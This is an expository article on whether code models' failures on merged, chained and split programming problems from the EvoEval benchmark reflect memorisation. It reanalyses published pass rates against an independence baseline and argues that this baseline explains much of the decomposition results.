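# Memorisation as an explanation of code models' failures on combined and split programming tasks

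## What would it mean for a code model to memorise or to generalise?

A code model is a language model that people use to write or repair programs, whether or not its makers trained it mainly on code. Such a model may solve two small programming problems separately but fail on a problem that combines them, or solve a problem but fail on one of the smaller problems it splits into. A programmer who can solve the parts can usually solve the whole, and vice versa, so these failures raise the suspicion that the model recovered its solutions from its training data instead of working them out. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, offered this as one possible explanation of results on EvoEval, a set of test problems that they derived from older ones. Whether it is right depends on what "memorise" means and on what else could cause the same failures.

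### Training and grading

A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. For code models, much of this text is published code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's Codex, which was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Training a model to predict the next token rewards both storing a file and learning the regularities behind it, since both make the file easier to predict.

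Later training often adds another signal. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a move from "learning from examples" to "learning from outcomes". In reinforcement learning on code, the model writes a program, a computer runs it against tests, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to write programs that pass. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes such training on a broad range of everyday coding tasks as well as contest puzzles. This makes it harder to think of a current code model as only copying, but it doesn't rule copying out, because a recalled program that passes earns the same reward as one worked out from scratch.

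Researchers also grade code models by running tests. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval for this purpose. It contains 164 short Python problems, each with a function's name and inputs, a description of what the function should do (the docstring), a reference solution and, on average, 7.7 tests. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many other sources. A benchmark is contaminated for a model when its problems or solutions are in that model's training data. Writing new problems could only prevent this for models trained before the problems came out. Copies of the solutions have since appeared in public repositories, so later models may have been trained on them.

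Researchers test a model's programs rather than compare them with a reference solution because two correct programs can have hardly a line in common. Chen and colleagues found that a standard measure of text similarity often scored Codex's wrong programs higher than its right ones. Tests avoid that problem, but they check a program only on the inputs someone thought to try, and no number of them can show whether the model memorised the program or worked it out. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, and the measured success of some models fell by up to 19.3%.

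The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all tests. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate pass@k for a problem, Chen and colleagues generate n programs, count the c that pass, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. For k = 1 this comes to c/n, the plain fraction of programs that pass. Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval in 2021. Frontier models now score above 90%, as Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, note, so the original problems no longer separate the strong ones.

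A model can answer the same problem differently each time because it normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding and gives one deterministic answer per problem. Xia and colleagues graded their models on answers produced this way.

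Greedy decoding takes little compute and is repeatable, but it reduces a model's chance of solving a problem to a pass or a fail. For three HumanEval problems, Chen and colleagues put the chance that one sampled Codex program would pass at 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Greedy decoding would have shown only whether each problem was solved. "The model solves A" therefore means that the one program it generated for A by greedy decoding passed. A small change in the prompt might well reverse the result on a borderline problem, and combining A with another problem is a larger change.

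### Recitation, functional recall and synthesis

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, distinguish three routes to a correct program.

- **Recitation** reproduces a stored program nearly word for word. The output is correct only because the stored text was.
- **Functional recall**, which Maveli and colleagues call retrieval, reproduces the logic of a program seen in training. The wording, and even the programming language, may be new.
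- **Synthesis** works out, from the problem statement, a program that the model has not seen.

One of the HumanEval problems, `vowels_count`, shows the difference. The task is to count the vowels in a word. The letters a, e, i, o and u always count, in upper or lower case, and y counts only at the end of the word. "ACEDY" therefore has three vowels. A short solution is:

```python
def vowels_count(s):
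    return sum(c in "aeiouAEIOU" for c in s) + (s[-1:] in ("y", "Y"))
```

The first half counts the ordinary vowels, and the second half adds one if the last letter is y.

If a model's training data contained HumanEval's own solution, the model could recite it, variable names included. Functional recall would not require having seen HumanEval, because vowel counters are a stock exercise and a model trained on hundreds of them can write the routine afresh. Training data contains many such related programs. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) pairs a Python exercise on reversing the vowels in a string with a Java program, found in a training corpus, that does the same job by a different method. The model would need synthesis for the clause about y, which ordinary vowel counters lack and which it has to get from the problem statement.

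Suppose someone changes a vowel-counting task so that y counts as a vowel only at the start of a word. A model that recites will produce the old program, which now fails. A model that uses functional recall will produce an otherwise correct vowel counter that omits the y rule or applies it in the usual place. A model that synthesises a program will, if it succeeds, apply the rule where the new task description requires it.

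Chen and colleagues print eight answers that Codex gave to the original `vowels_count` problem, all of them wrong. Three count a, e, i, o and u but ignore y, four count y wherever it occurs, and one returns zero for every word. The three that ignore y look like recall of the plain vowel counter, but a model that worked from the problem statement and missed the clause about y would write the same program. For the four that count y everywhere, the model either picked up something from the statement or reproduced a different stock routine in which y is a vowel. Reading the programs does not show whether the model recalled them or worked them out. Maveli and colleagues accept the same limit on their own experiments, saying that outputs alone cannot fully separate recall from synthesis. They write that separating the two would require tracing which training examples influenced an answer, or finding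 a test on which a recalled program and a synthesised one should behave differently.

Some of the disagreement about memorisation is about whether functional recall counts as memorisation or generalisation. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, report that a prominent definition of memorisation covers only the exact reproduction of training text. They describe generalisation as using patterns in the training data to produce novel outputs. A freshly worded vowel counter is generalisation under these definitions. Xia and colleagues suggest that models "memorize or recover seen outputs" and cannot generalise the concepts, and on that view the same program may well be memorisation. Showing that a model's program matches nothing in its training data therefore rules out recitation but not functional recall.

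Synthesis also involves memory. Every programmer who writes the y clause remembers how to look up the last letter of a string. The result is synthesis because the logic of the program as a whole is new to whoever writes it, and that logic can be more or less new.

### Why one model can do all three

A single model can both memorise and generalise. For example, a language model can form "jumped" from "jump" by rule, but it has to memorise "went" as the past tense of "go" because no rule produces it. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of learning in which both abilities can be measured.

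In Farné and colleagues' set-up, each training example is a list of numbers x with a label, +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a rule and is the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers in x, where the weights are fixed and hidden from the learner. With probability ε, a coin flip decides the label, so the learner can only memorise it. The learner is not told which labels are random. They test the same trained system on new examples that follow the rule and on the old coin-flip examples, and find that a system with enough spare capacity can do well on both. Learning the rule and memorising the coin-flip labels still compete to some extent. A penalty that keeps the learned weights small can help the system learn the rule but worsen its recall of those labels.

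Their systems are far simpler than a code model, and the result does not indicate how any code model divides its capacity. It does show that evidence of storage in one place is not evidence against rule-learning in another. This also applies within a single answer, since a model may recall the first half of `vowels_count` and synthesise the second. The question is therefore how much recitation, functional recall and synthesis each contribute to a particular result.

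### Combining problems and splitting them

Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve new combinations of things one can already do separately. In *Compositional Generalization and Decomposition in Neural Program Synthesis*, Shi, Hong and colleagues (2022) define it more strictly for programming, requiring test tasks to use components that occurred in training, but in combinations distributed differently from those in training. They list seven ways to test for it. One divides the operations into two families, trains the model on programs that combine operations within a family, and tests it on programs that combine operations across the two. Other tests require longer programs than any in training, a familiar pair of operations in the reverse order, or an operation that appeared in training only in isolation.

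All seven tests require that the experimenter chose the training data, but nobody outside the company knows which combinations a commercial code model was trained on. Xia and colleagues instead take problems that a model has been shown to solve one at a time and check whether it also solves them together. This is practical, but it weakens the inference, because the model may solve the separate problems by recall, and a combination that looks new may have occurred somewhere in training.

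One of their examples is simple enough to use throughout. The first problem is to write `add(x, y)`, which returns the sum of two integers. The second is to write a function that takes a positive integer and returns the product of its odd digits, or 0 if all its digits are even. The combined problem is to add x and y and return the product of the sum's odd digits. With x = 120 and y = 115, the sum is 235, its odd digits are 3 and 5, and the answer is 15. If A is the first function and B the second, the solution is B(A(x, y)), so joining two correct functions takes only one more line.

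Conversely, decomposition breaks a task into smaller ones. Shi and colleagues regard it as a promising route to compositional generalisation, since someone who can isolate the parts of a new problem can solve each using familiar methods. A decomposition test gives a model the larger problem and then, separately, the smaller ones.

### The rival explanations

Suppose a model writes each of two functions correctly but fails on the problem that combines them. Recall is one of several accounts that easily explain this, since the training data may contain both functions but not their combination.

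A model may do worse on combined tasks simply because errors accumulate. If it gets each part right with probability p, and the parts fail independently, it gets all N parts right with probability p^N. At p = 0.9, that is 81% for two parts and 73% for three. A decline that matches this independence baseline needs no further explanation. Fang and colleagues call a failure on a combined task an interference error if the model can solve each part separately. If such errors push success well below p^N, the cause may be the interaction between the parts.

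The combined problem may also be harder for reasons unrelated to combination, such as an extra rule that neither parent problem had (a difficulty mismatch). Or its wording or form may be unlike what is common in the training data (a distribution shift).

Finally, the benchmark may be at fault. *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (2024) gives two examples of tests that a language model wrote for `vowels_count`. One test expected "crypt" to contain one vowel, which contradicts the rule about y. The other expected 0 for an empty string, but the description doesn't cover that case and the reference program crashes on it. The digit problem has a similar gap, because its second half assumes a positive integer and x and y may add up to a negative one. Fang and colleagues guard against unsolvable tasks by including a combined task only if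 a reference solution passes the same check that later grades the models.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, even for a single failure. The table shows what each would look like in the digit problem and which observation would favour it over the others.

| Explanation | How the digit problem might go wrong | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model writes the familiar digit function and leaves out the addition. | Among equally hard tasks, success depends on whether the training data held a solution. Wrong answers are often correct programs for the old problem. |
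| Accumulated errors | The model makes an ordinary slip in one half. | Success falls as p^N and no faster, for familiar and unfamiliar parts alike. |
| Difficulty mismatch | The combined version has an extra rule, such as skipping repeated digits. | New single problems of the same difficulty cause just as many failures. |
| Distribution shift | The model misreads an unusual description that runs two tasks together. | Restating the task in a common form restores success, even if the training data held no solution to it. |
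| Faulty benchmark | A test uses a negative sum, for which the statement settles no answer. | Correcting the tests turns failures into passes with no change to the programs. |
| Interaction between parts | The model multiplies the odd digits of x and y, not those of their sum. | The model solves each part alone but falls below p^N on the whole. It recovers when the same parts stand side by side and exchange no results. |

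## What happened when problems were combined and split?

Code models had trouble with combined tasks well before EvoEval. In 2021, OpenAI measured the problem in Codex, using steps so simple that their difficulty seemed to contribute little to the failures.

### Chains of string operations

Chen and colleagues wrote 13 instructions for changing a string of text and paired each with a line or so of Python that carries it out. The instructions include converting the string to lowercase (`s = s.lower()`), removing all the vowels, and adding the word "apples" after every word. To make a task with N steps, they listed N instructions in one docstring and joined the matching lines of code into a reference solution. They then had the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex write a function that performs all the steps.

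Each additional step cut the share of passing programs by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, the model completes a chain of five steps 8 to 27 times less often than a chain of two. Chen and colleagues contrasted this with human programmers, who they thought should be able to complete a chain of any length if they can complete a chain of two. They report no test of human programmers, but the expectation is reasonable because a third step of this kind requires no new skill.

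The independence baseline p^N also predicts a fall by a constant factor per step, here with p between a third and a half. That is a low success rate for one-line instructions. Either the steps interfered with one another or some were harder than they look, and at least one was. For "remove every third character from the string", the reference code deletes the first, fourth and seventh characters, because Python counts from zero. It turns "seaside" into "eaid", whereas someone who deletes the third and sixth letters gets "sesie". A model that reads the instruction in the usual way will fail almost any chain that contains it, and longer chains are more likely to contain it. Chen and colleagues also presented the experiment as an illustration of what happens when docstrings get longer, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the description's length.

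Codex also made mistakes in matching operations to variables. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the task is to take four numbers x, y, z and w, add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four. With x = 10, y = 2, z = 3 and w = 5, the answer is 6 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 90. Codex's program does the simple arithmetic of y + 3 and x − 4 but doesn't use either result in the product. It returns z × w, which is 15.

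Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Parsel*, attribute the chaining result to accumulated errors, since every new token is another chance to break the program. They repeated the experiment with a later version of Codex and with their own system, Parsel, which has a model write several versions of each step as separate functions and then tries them in different combinations. As the chains grew longer, recombining the parts of two programs solved more tasks than 16 whole programs from Codex. Two versions of each of five functions make 32 possible programs, so a good version of one step can still be used even if it was first written alongside a bad version of another. This suggests that Codex could often write the individual steps but seldom got all of them right in one program. It does not show whether Codex recalled the steps or worked them out.

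### From HumanEval to EvoEval

Chen and colleagues' string operations were artificial. Xia and colleagues, who posted their paper on 28 March 2024, combined and split whole HumanEval problems instead. They didn't write most of the new problems by hand. They had GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, rewrite the old ones in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a HumanEval problem, or two if it is to combine them, with an instruction on how to change it. It writes a new problem.
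2. GPT-4 writes a solution. It also takes test inputs from the new docstring or, if there are none, makes some up. Running the solution on these inputs gives the expected outputs.
3. GPT-4 adds the inputs and outputs to the docstring as examples, or corrects the examples already there.
4. GPT-4 solves the revised problem afresh. If the new solution and the old one give the same outputs, the loop ends. If they differ, GPT-4 rewords the problem and the process repeats.

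The last step, a self-consistency check, catches wording that GPT-4 interprets differently on different occasions, but it misses a misreading that GPT-4 makes every time. Xia and colleagues therefore examined each problem and reference solution themselves and corrected the faults they found, though they don't say how many there were. They then generated more tests using the method that Liu, Xia and colleagues had used to extend HumanEval. The combined problems have about 52 tests each, compared with fewer than ten per problem in HumanEval.

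The researchers graded each model's program by running it on the test inputs and comparing its outputs with those of the reference solution. The outputs had to match exactly, or to within a millionth for decimal numbers, though some problems with several right answers had their own checkers. Any error left in a reference solution would therefore count against a correct program. GPT-4 had largely written the problems and reference solutions, and it was also one of the models tested.

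The main collection has 828 problems in seven sets. Five sets of 100 problems each change what the programmer has to do, by making a problem harder, giving it an unusual story, altering a detail, combining it with another problem (the COMBINE set) or supplying helper functions. The other two sets, of 164 problems each, only reword the original problems. Xia and colleagues made two sets outside the 828, COMBINE-NAIVE and DECOMPOSE, to look more closely at combining and splitting.

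They later gave a talk on the work at COLM 2024, a conference on language models. The abstract of the published version, reproduced in Hugging Face's *COLM2024 papers*, has the same main figures as the March version. Across 51 models, success was on average 39.4% lower on EvoEval than on HumanEval, with drops ranging from 19.6% to 47.7%. EvoEval's public code repository includes the programs the models wrote, so other researchers can inspect individual failures.

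### Merged problems: COMBINE

To make COMBINE, Xia and colleagues paired HumanEval problems that take the same type of input and told GPT-4 to merge each pair "in a logical way", placing the concepts from both problems in "a novel context". The merged problem could not simply return the two answers side by side or require inputs that the solution never uses. One result merges `vowels_count` with a problem about the planets, and the task is to return the vowels in each planet's name, sorted by the order of the orbits.

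Another, `grade_with_same_chars`, shows how such a problem can go wrong. One parent problem converts grade averages into letters: 4.0 earns an A+, anything above 3.7 an A, anything above 3.3 an A−, and so on. The other checks whether two strings use the same characters, regardless of how often each occurs. In the merged problem, a teacher awards the letter grades only if a name and a course title use the same characters; otherwise, the function returns an empty list.

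GPT-4's answer gets both halves wrong. It compares the characters by sorting each string and checking whether the sorted versions match, which also compares how often each letter occurs. "aaabcd" and "dddcba" use the same four letters but don't match when sorted, so the program returns an empty list instead of the grades. Xia and colleagues point out this mistake. The program also awards each grade to averages at the boundary, although the problem requires them to be above it. For averages of 3, 1.7 and 2, its grading rule gives B+, C and C+ instead of B, C− and C.

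GPT-4 joined the two halves correctly, as its program returns grades if the strings pass its check and an empty list if they don't. Sorting two strings and comparing them is the standard test for anagrams, so GPT-4 may have recalled a familiar routine that didn't quite fit. It may equally have read the problem carelessly. Neither mistake is in how the two parts fit together, though having more to attend to may have made both more likely.

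Xia and colleagues counted how many of the 100 pairs each of the eight strongest models had solved as two separate problems, and how many of those pairs it also solved when they were merged. The composition percentage is the second number divided by the first. The last column of the table covers the pairs where the model had failed at least one of the two original problems.

| Model | Pairs solved separately | Of these, solved when merged | Composition percentage | Other pairs solved when merged |
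|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93 | 50 | 53.8% | 3 of 7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 79 | 38 | 48.1% | 7 of 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81 | 35 | 43.2% | 7 of 19 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 65 | 24 | 36.9% | 9 of 35 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 71 | 29 | 40.8% | 2 of 29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 19 | 30.2% | 6 of 37 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 62 | 18 | 29.0% | 6 of 38 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 46 | 19 | 41.3% | 4 of 54 |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their developers have long since released much stronger ones, so the percentages describe that generation only. Only GPT-4 solved more than half of the merged problems whose parents it had solved. With 93 pairs, the standard error on its score is about five percentage points, so its lead over GPT-4-Turbo could be chance. The general pattern is too large for that. Across all 51 models, success on COMBINE was on average 78.1% lower than on HumanEval, the steepest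 drop of the five sets that change the task. (This is a relative drop. GPT-4 went from 82.3% to 53.0%, which is 36% lower.)

Xia and colleagues wrote that COMBINE demonstrates "for the first time" that models with high pass rates on simple Python tasks still struggle to compose the concepts involved. Chen and colleagues had already reported a similar result for Python string operations. COMBINE's new step was to check, problem by problem, that a model could solve both parent problems before testing it on the combination.

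The paper makes two observations that bear on why models failed, the first about wording. Xia and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn every docstring into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then plotted the lists in two dimensions. The COMBINE problems fell in the same region as the HumanEval ones, while the problems with unusual stories landed well away from them, so the COMBINE problems are not about strange subjects. However, they are nearly twice as long as the originals, and the plot is weak evidence of whether a model has often met two such tasks in one description.

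The other observation concerns two models with similar HumanEval scores. WizardCoder-1.1 solved 48% of the problems that GPT-4 had made harder, but only 20% of those in COMBINE. Phind-CodeLlama-2 solved 22% of the harder problems and 25% of those in COMBINE. Xia and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training data. WizardCoder was trained on problems rewritten to be more complex, while Phind was trained on a collection of high-quality programming problems. If they are right, success on combined problems depends on what a model was trained on as well as its general ability. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the two models differ in other ways too.

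### Plain chains: COMBINE-NAIVE

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a merged problem may contain logic that neither original problem had, so they built COMBINE-NAIVE to remove that complication. Every problem in it has the form B(A(x)), where A and B are HumanEval problems with no logic added between them.

Two docstrings pasted together would be confusing, so the researchers wrote two versions of each HumanEval problem by hand, one for when it comes first in a combined problem and one for when it comes second. They then paired problems at random, keeping only pairs in which the first problem's output is of the type that the second takes as input. This produced 1,074 combined problems.

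The digit problem from the previous section is one of them. Its docstring begins with "First" and the instruction to add x and y. The second part opens with "Next, given the resulting positive integer n", followed by the original instruction to multiply the odd digits. A correct solution is short:

```python
from math import prod

def add_digits(x, y):
    n = x + y
    odd = [int(d) for d in str(n) if int(d) % 2 == 1]
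    return prod(odd) if odd else 0
```

The first line of the function body solves problem A, and the other two solve problem B. The model doesn't receive its earlier solutions to A and B, so it has to write both again from the new docstring, and a mistake in either makes the combined solution fail.

| Model | Pairs solved separately | Of these, solved when chained | Composition percentage | Other pairs solved when chained |
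|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,018 | 766 | 75.2% | 7 of 56 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 863 | 407 | 47.2% | 64 of 211 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 796 | 359 | 45.1% | 97 of 278 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 799 | 474 | 59.3% | 80 of 275 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 740 | 462 | 62.4% | 100 of 334 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 592 | 286 | 48.3% | 150 of 482 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 634 | 393 | 62.0% | 147 of 440 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 364 | 225 | 61.8% | 242 of 710 |

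For six of the models, the composition percentage is 18 to 33 points higher on the chains than on COMBINE. This would be expected if extra logic had caused many of the failures on COMBINE, although the two sets also use different pairs of parents. Xia and colleagues emphasised that even the best model still failed a quarter of the chains whose two parts it had solved.

The other two models hardly benefited. Claude 3 Opus rose by two points and GPT-4-Turbo fell by one. GPT-4-Turbo had a slightly higher HumanEval score than GPT-4 (83.5% against 82.3%), yet on the plain chains it trailed GPT-4 by 28 points and scored below the much smaller DeepSeek Coder 7B. COMBINE-NAIVE therefore doesn't simply measure the same ability as HumanEval at a higher difficulty.

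The 1,074 pairs also provide less evidence than 1,074 unrelated problems would, because each HumanEval problem must occur about 13 times among them on average. If a model mishandles the chained wording of one problem, it may fail a dozen pairs for the same reason.

The last column of the table fits less well with the idea that a model must be able to solve a chain's parts to solve the chain. More than half of the chains that Gemini solved (242 of 467) had at least one parent that it had failed. This can happen if A passes B only inputs that a faulty version of B handles correctly, or if the model's single greedy answer to the parent happened to be wrong.

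### Split problems: DECOMPOSE

For DECOMPOSE, Xia and colleagues selected 50 HumanEval problems and had GPT-4 split each into "2 smaller sub problems". The resulting 100 problems went through the same checks as the rest of EvoEval. The brief instruction to GPT-4 didn't require that the two solutions together solve the original problem, or that each new problem be easier for a model than the original.

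The paper prints the instruction but no example of a split problem. `vowels_count`, for example, could be split into one function that counts the letters a, e, i, o and u in a word, in upper or lower case, and another that returns 1 if the word ends in y and 0 if it doesn't. For "ACEDY", the first function returns 2 and the second returns 1, and their sum, 3, is the answer to the original problem.

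A model's decomposition percentage is how often it solved both smaller problems when it solved the parent problem. Its recomposition percentage is how often it solved both smaller problems when it failed the parent.

| Model | Parents solved | Both halves solved | Decomposition percentage | Parents failed | Both halves solved | Recomposition percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47 | 37 | 78.7% | 3 | 0 | 0.0% |
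| GPT-4-Turbo | 39 | 29 | 74.4% | 11 | 4 | 36.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 39 | 26 | 66.7% | 11 | 6 | 54.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 33 | 19 | 57.6% | 17 | 11 | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 33 | 18 | 54.5% | 17 | 8 | 47.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28 | 16 | 57.1% | 22 | 11 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 27 | 18 | 66.7% | 23 | 9 | 39.1% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 19 | 13 | 68.4% | 31 | 10 | 32.3% |

Every model failed at least one half of some problems it had solved whole, though nearly always only one. No model failed both halves of more than two such problems, and GPT-4 and Gemini never failed both.

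Some of these percentages are based on very few problems. GPT-4's recomposition percentage of zero is based on three. ChatGPT's figures are based on more, and they are the oddest in the table, because it solved both halves more often when it had failed the parent problem (11 of 17) than when it had solved the parent (19 of 33). These samples are too small to establish that the difference is real.

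### What Xia and colleagues concluded

Xia and colleagues concluded from COMBINE and COMBINE-NAIVE that models struggle to compose concepts they can handle separately, and they hoped new training methods would fix this. They did not bring up memorisation for these results, but they did for DECOMPOSE. Elsewhere in the paper, they raised memorisation or contamination as a possible reason why some models do worse on slightly altered problems.

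There they write that models do not achieve a high decomposition percentage and offer "one possible interpretation", that training leads models to memorise or recover outputs they have seen, and that when writing programs they "cannot generalize the concepts from training data". In the next sentence they say that this "is demonstrated by" the models' failures on smaller problems made from harder ones they had solved. "Demonstrated" is a much stronger claim than "possible", and the discussion of DECOMPOSE contains no further experiment to support it. For instance, they did not compare parent problems whose solutions were in a model's training data with parent problems whose solutions were not.

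A model that has stored the solution to a whole problem can produce it without being able to solve the parts. For example, if the task is to count only a, e, i, o and u, a model that recites `vowels_count` also counts the y in "ACEDY" and returns 3 instead of 2. It fails the smaller problem despite having solved the larger one. A model that had worked out the original solution from its parts should seldom do this.

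Xia and colleagues also discuss the opposite result, that models sometimes solve both smaller problems after failing the parent. They compare this to planning, in which a model breaks a hard problem into easier ones before writing any code. They hoped later work would produce models that can apply what they know about a difficult problem to its parts and use the parts to solve problems that models could not solve before.

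## Do those results show memorisation?

Xia and colleagues put their case for memorisation in two sentences. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. If a model has generalised the concepts in a problem, it can solve smaller problems that use those concepts.
2. Code models often solve a problem but fail a smaller problem made from it.
3. So code models often solve problems whose concepts they have not generalised.
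4. A model that solves a problem without generalising its concepts has memorised the solution or recovered it from its training data.

A model that has generalised a concept may still slip when applying it, and a smaller problem may be vague or contain a difficulty that its parent lacked. Failures on the smaller problems are evidence that code models often succeed by memorisation only if those failures are more common than these causes would make them. Xia and colleagues don't estimate how high the decomposition percentages would be for a model that had generalised. The calculations that follow use their published counts but are not theirs.

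### Two chances to fail

A parent problem counts towards the decomposition percentage only if the model solves both halves. If it solves each half with probability p, and solving one doesn't change its chance of solving the other, it solves both with probability p², the independence baseline.

According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), this rule assumes that the model solves each part of a combined task as often as it solves that part alone, and that its success on one part is independent of its success on the other. For DECOMPOSE, only the independence assumption matters, because the model answers the two halves separately.

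GPT-4 solved both halves of 37 parent problems and one half of the other 13, so it solved 87 of the 100 smaller problems. If the halves failed independently, it would be expected to solve both halves of 76% of the parent problems (0.87²), and it solved both halves of 74%.

| Model | Parents solved | Smaller problems solved | Both halves, if independent | Both halves, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
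| GPT-4 | 94% | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 81% | 66% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 66% | 77% | 59% | 60% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 66% | 75% | 56% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56% | 75% | 56% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 54% | 73% | 53% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 38% | 70% | 49% | 46% |

The prediction is within five points of the observed figure for all eight models. For the decomposition percentage, which covers only the parents that a model solved, it is within three points of the published figure for every model. GPT-4, for example, solved 84 of the 94 halves of those parents, or 89%. Squaring that gives 80%, and its decomposition percentage is 79%.

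The decomposition percentages therefore look low largely because each one requires two successes. If GPT-4 had split every problem into four parts and solved each part 87% of the time, the figure would have dropped to 57% without the model relying any more on memory.

The match reduces what needs explaining to ten failed halves out of 94 for GPT-4, and 97 out of 530 for all eight models together. It doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model could recall some halves and not others. Nor does it establish that the halves fail independently. If every parent split into one half that GPT-4 always solves and one that it solves 74% of the time, GPT-4 would also solve 87% of the halves and 74% of the pairs.

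Seven of the eight models also solved a larger share of the smaller problems than of the parents. Solutions to the parents had been in public repositories for years, whereas GPT-4 had only just written the smaller problems. If the models had depended mainly on memorised solutions to HumanEval, they should have done better on the parents. Only GPT-4 did, and that may instead be because of how the 50 parents were selected.

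### Does solving the parent help?

If a model builds its solutions to parent problems from parts, it should do better on the halves of parents it solved than on the halves of parents it failed, but it should show no such advantage if it recites those solutions.

| Model | Halves solved, parent solved | Halves solved, parent failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89% (84 of 94) | 50% (3 of 6) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86% (67 of 78) | 64% (14 of 22) |
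| Claude 3 Opus | 81% (63 of 78) | 77% (17 of 22) |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 77% (51 of 66) | 76% (26 of 34) |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 76% (50 of 66) | 74% (25 of 34) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% (42 of 56) | 75% (33 of 44) |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 81% (44 of 54) | 63% (29 of 46) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 84% (32 of 38) | 61% (38 of 62) |

Solving the parent made practically no difference to whether ChatGPT and Claude 3 Haiku solved the halves, and little difference for Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek Coder 33B. We would expect this if the models were reciting. However, the same pattern would appear if a model failed parents for reasons unrelated to the halves, such as a long description, a mistake in joining the halves or an unlucky answer. ChatGPT solved 76% of the halves of parents it had failed, so it can't usually have failed because it was unable to solve the halves.

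Gemini did much better on the halves of parents it had solved than on the halves of parents it had failed. The gap is 23 points, with a standard error of about nine, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek Coder 7B have gaps of roughly 20 points. GPT-4's gap is the largest, but it is based on three failed parents. These gaps are evidence against recitation as the main source of those models' solutions, but not against functional recall, which could supply both `vowels_count` and its halves. The gaps could also arise because some parents are easier than others and split into easier halves.

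The models solved between 70% and 87% of the smaller problems overall, which counts against the claim that they "cannot generalize the concepts from training data". All eight models predate the paper, so none could have reproduced a memorised answer to the DECOMPOSE problems as GPT-4 worded them. They may still have memorised the routines needed, because splitting a problem often produces a more common one. For example, counting the letters a, e, i, o and u is a more common exercise than `vowels_count` itself.

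But the argument fails whether or not the smaller problems were familiar. If they were familiar, a model that relies on recall should have solved them, so its failures need another explanation. If they were unfamiliar, its failures may indicate a reliance on recall, but it must have generalised to solve the 70% to 87% that it got right. The weaker claim that some solutions to parent problems came from memory, and that the models generalise less reliably than their HumanEval scores suggest, could still be true, but supporting it would require identifying those solutions.

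### Merged problems and single hard problems

The independence baseline alone can't explain the COMBINE results. GPT-4 scored 82.3% on HumanEval, which squares to 68%, but it solved only 53% of the merged problems. All 51 models fell short of the square of their HumanEval score. PaLM-2, an older Google model, solved 3% of the merged problems, against a baseline of 16%.

Comparing COMBINE with DIFFICULT is one way to test whether combining problems causes the failures. DIFFICULT consists of single problems that GPT-4 made harder, following instructions to add constraints, replace common requirements with rarer ones or add reasoning steps. The table gives the scores on both sets, along with two figures for the plain chains of COMBINE-NAIVE.

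| Model | DIFFICULT | COMBINE | Chains whose parents it solved separately | Chains it solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 53% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 45% | 80% | 44% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 42% | 74% | 42% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 33% | 33% | 74% | 52% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 47% | 31% | 69% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 25% | 55% | 41% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 37% | 24% | 59% | 50% |
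| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 37% | 23% | 34% | 43% |

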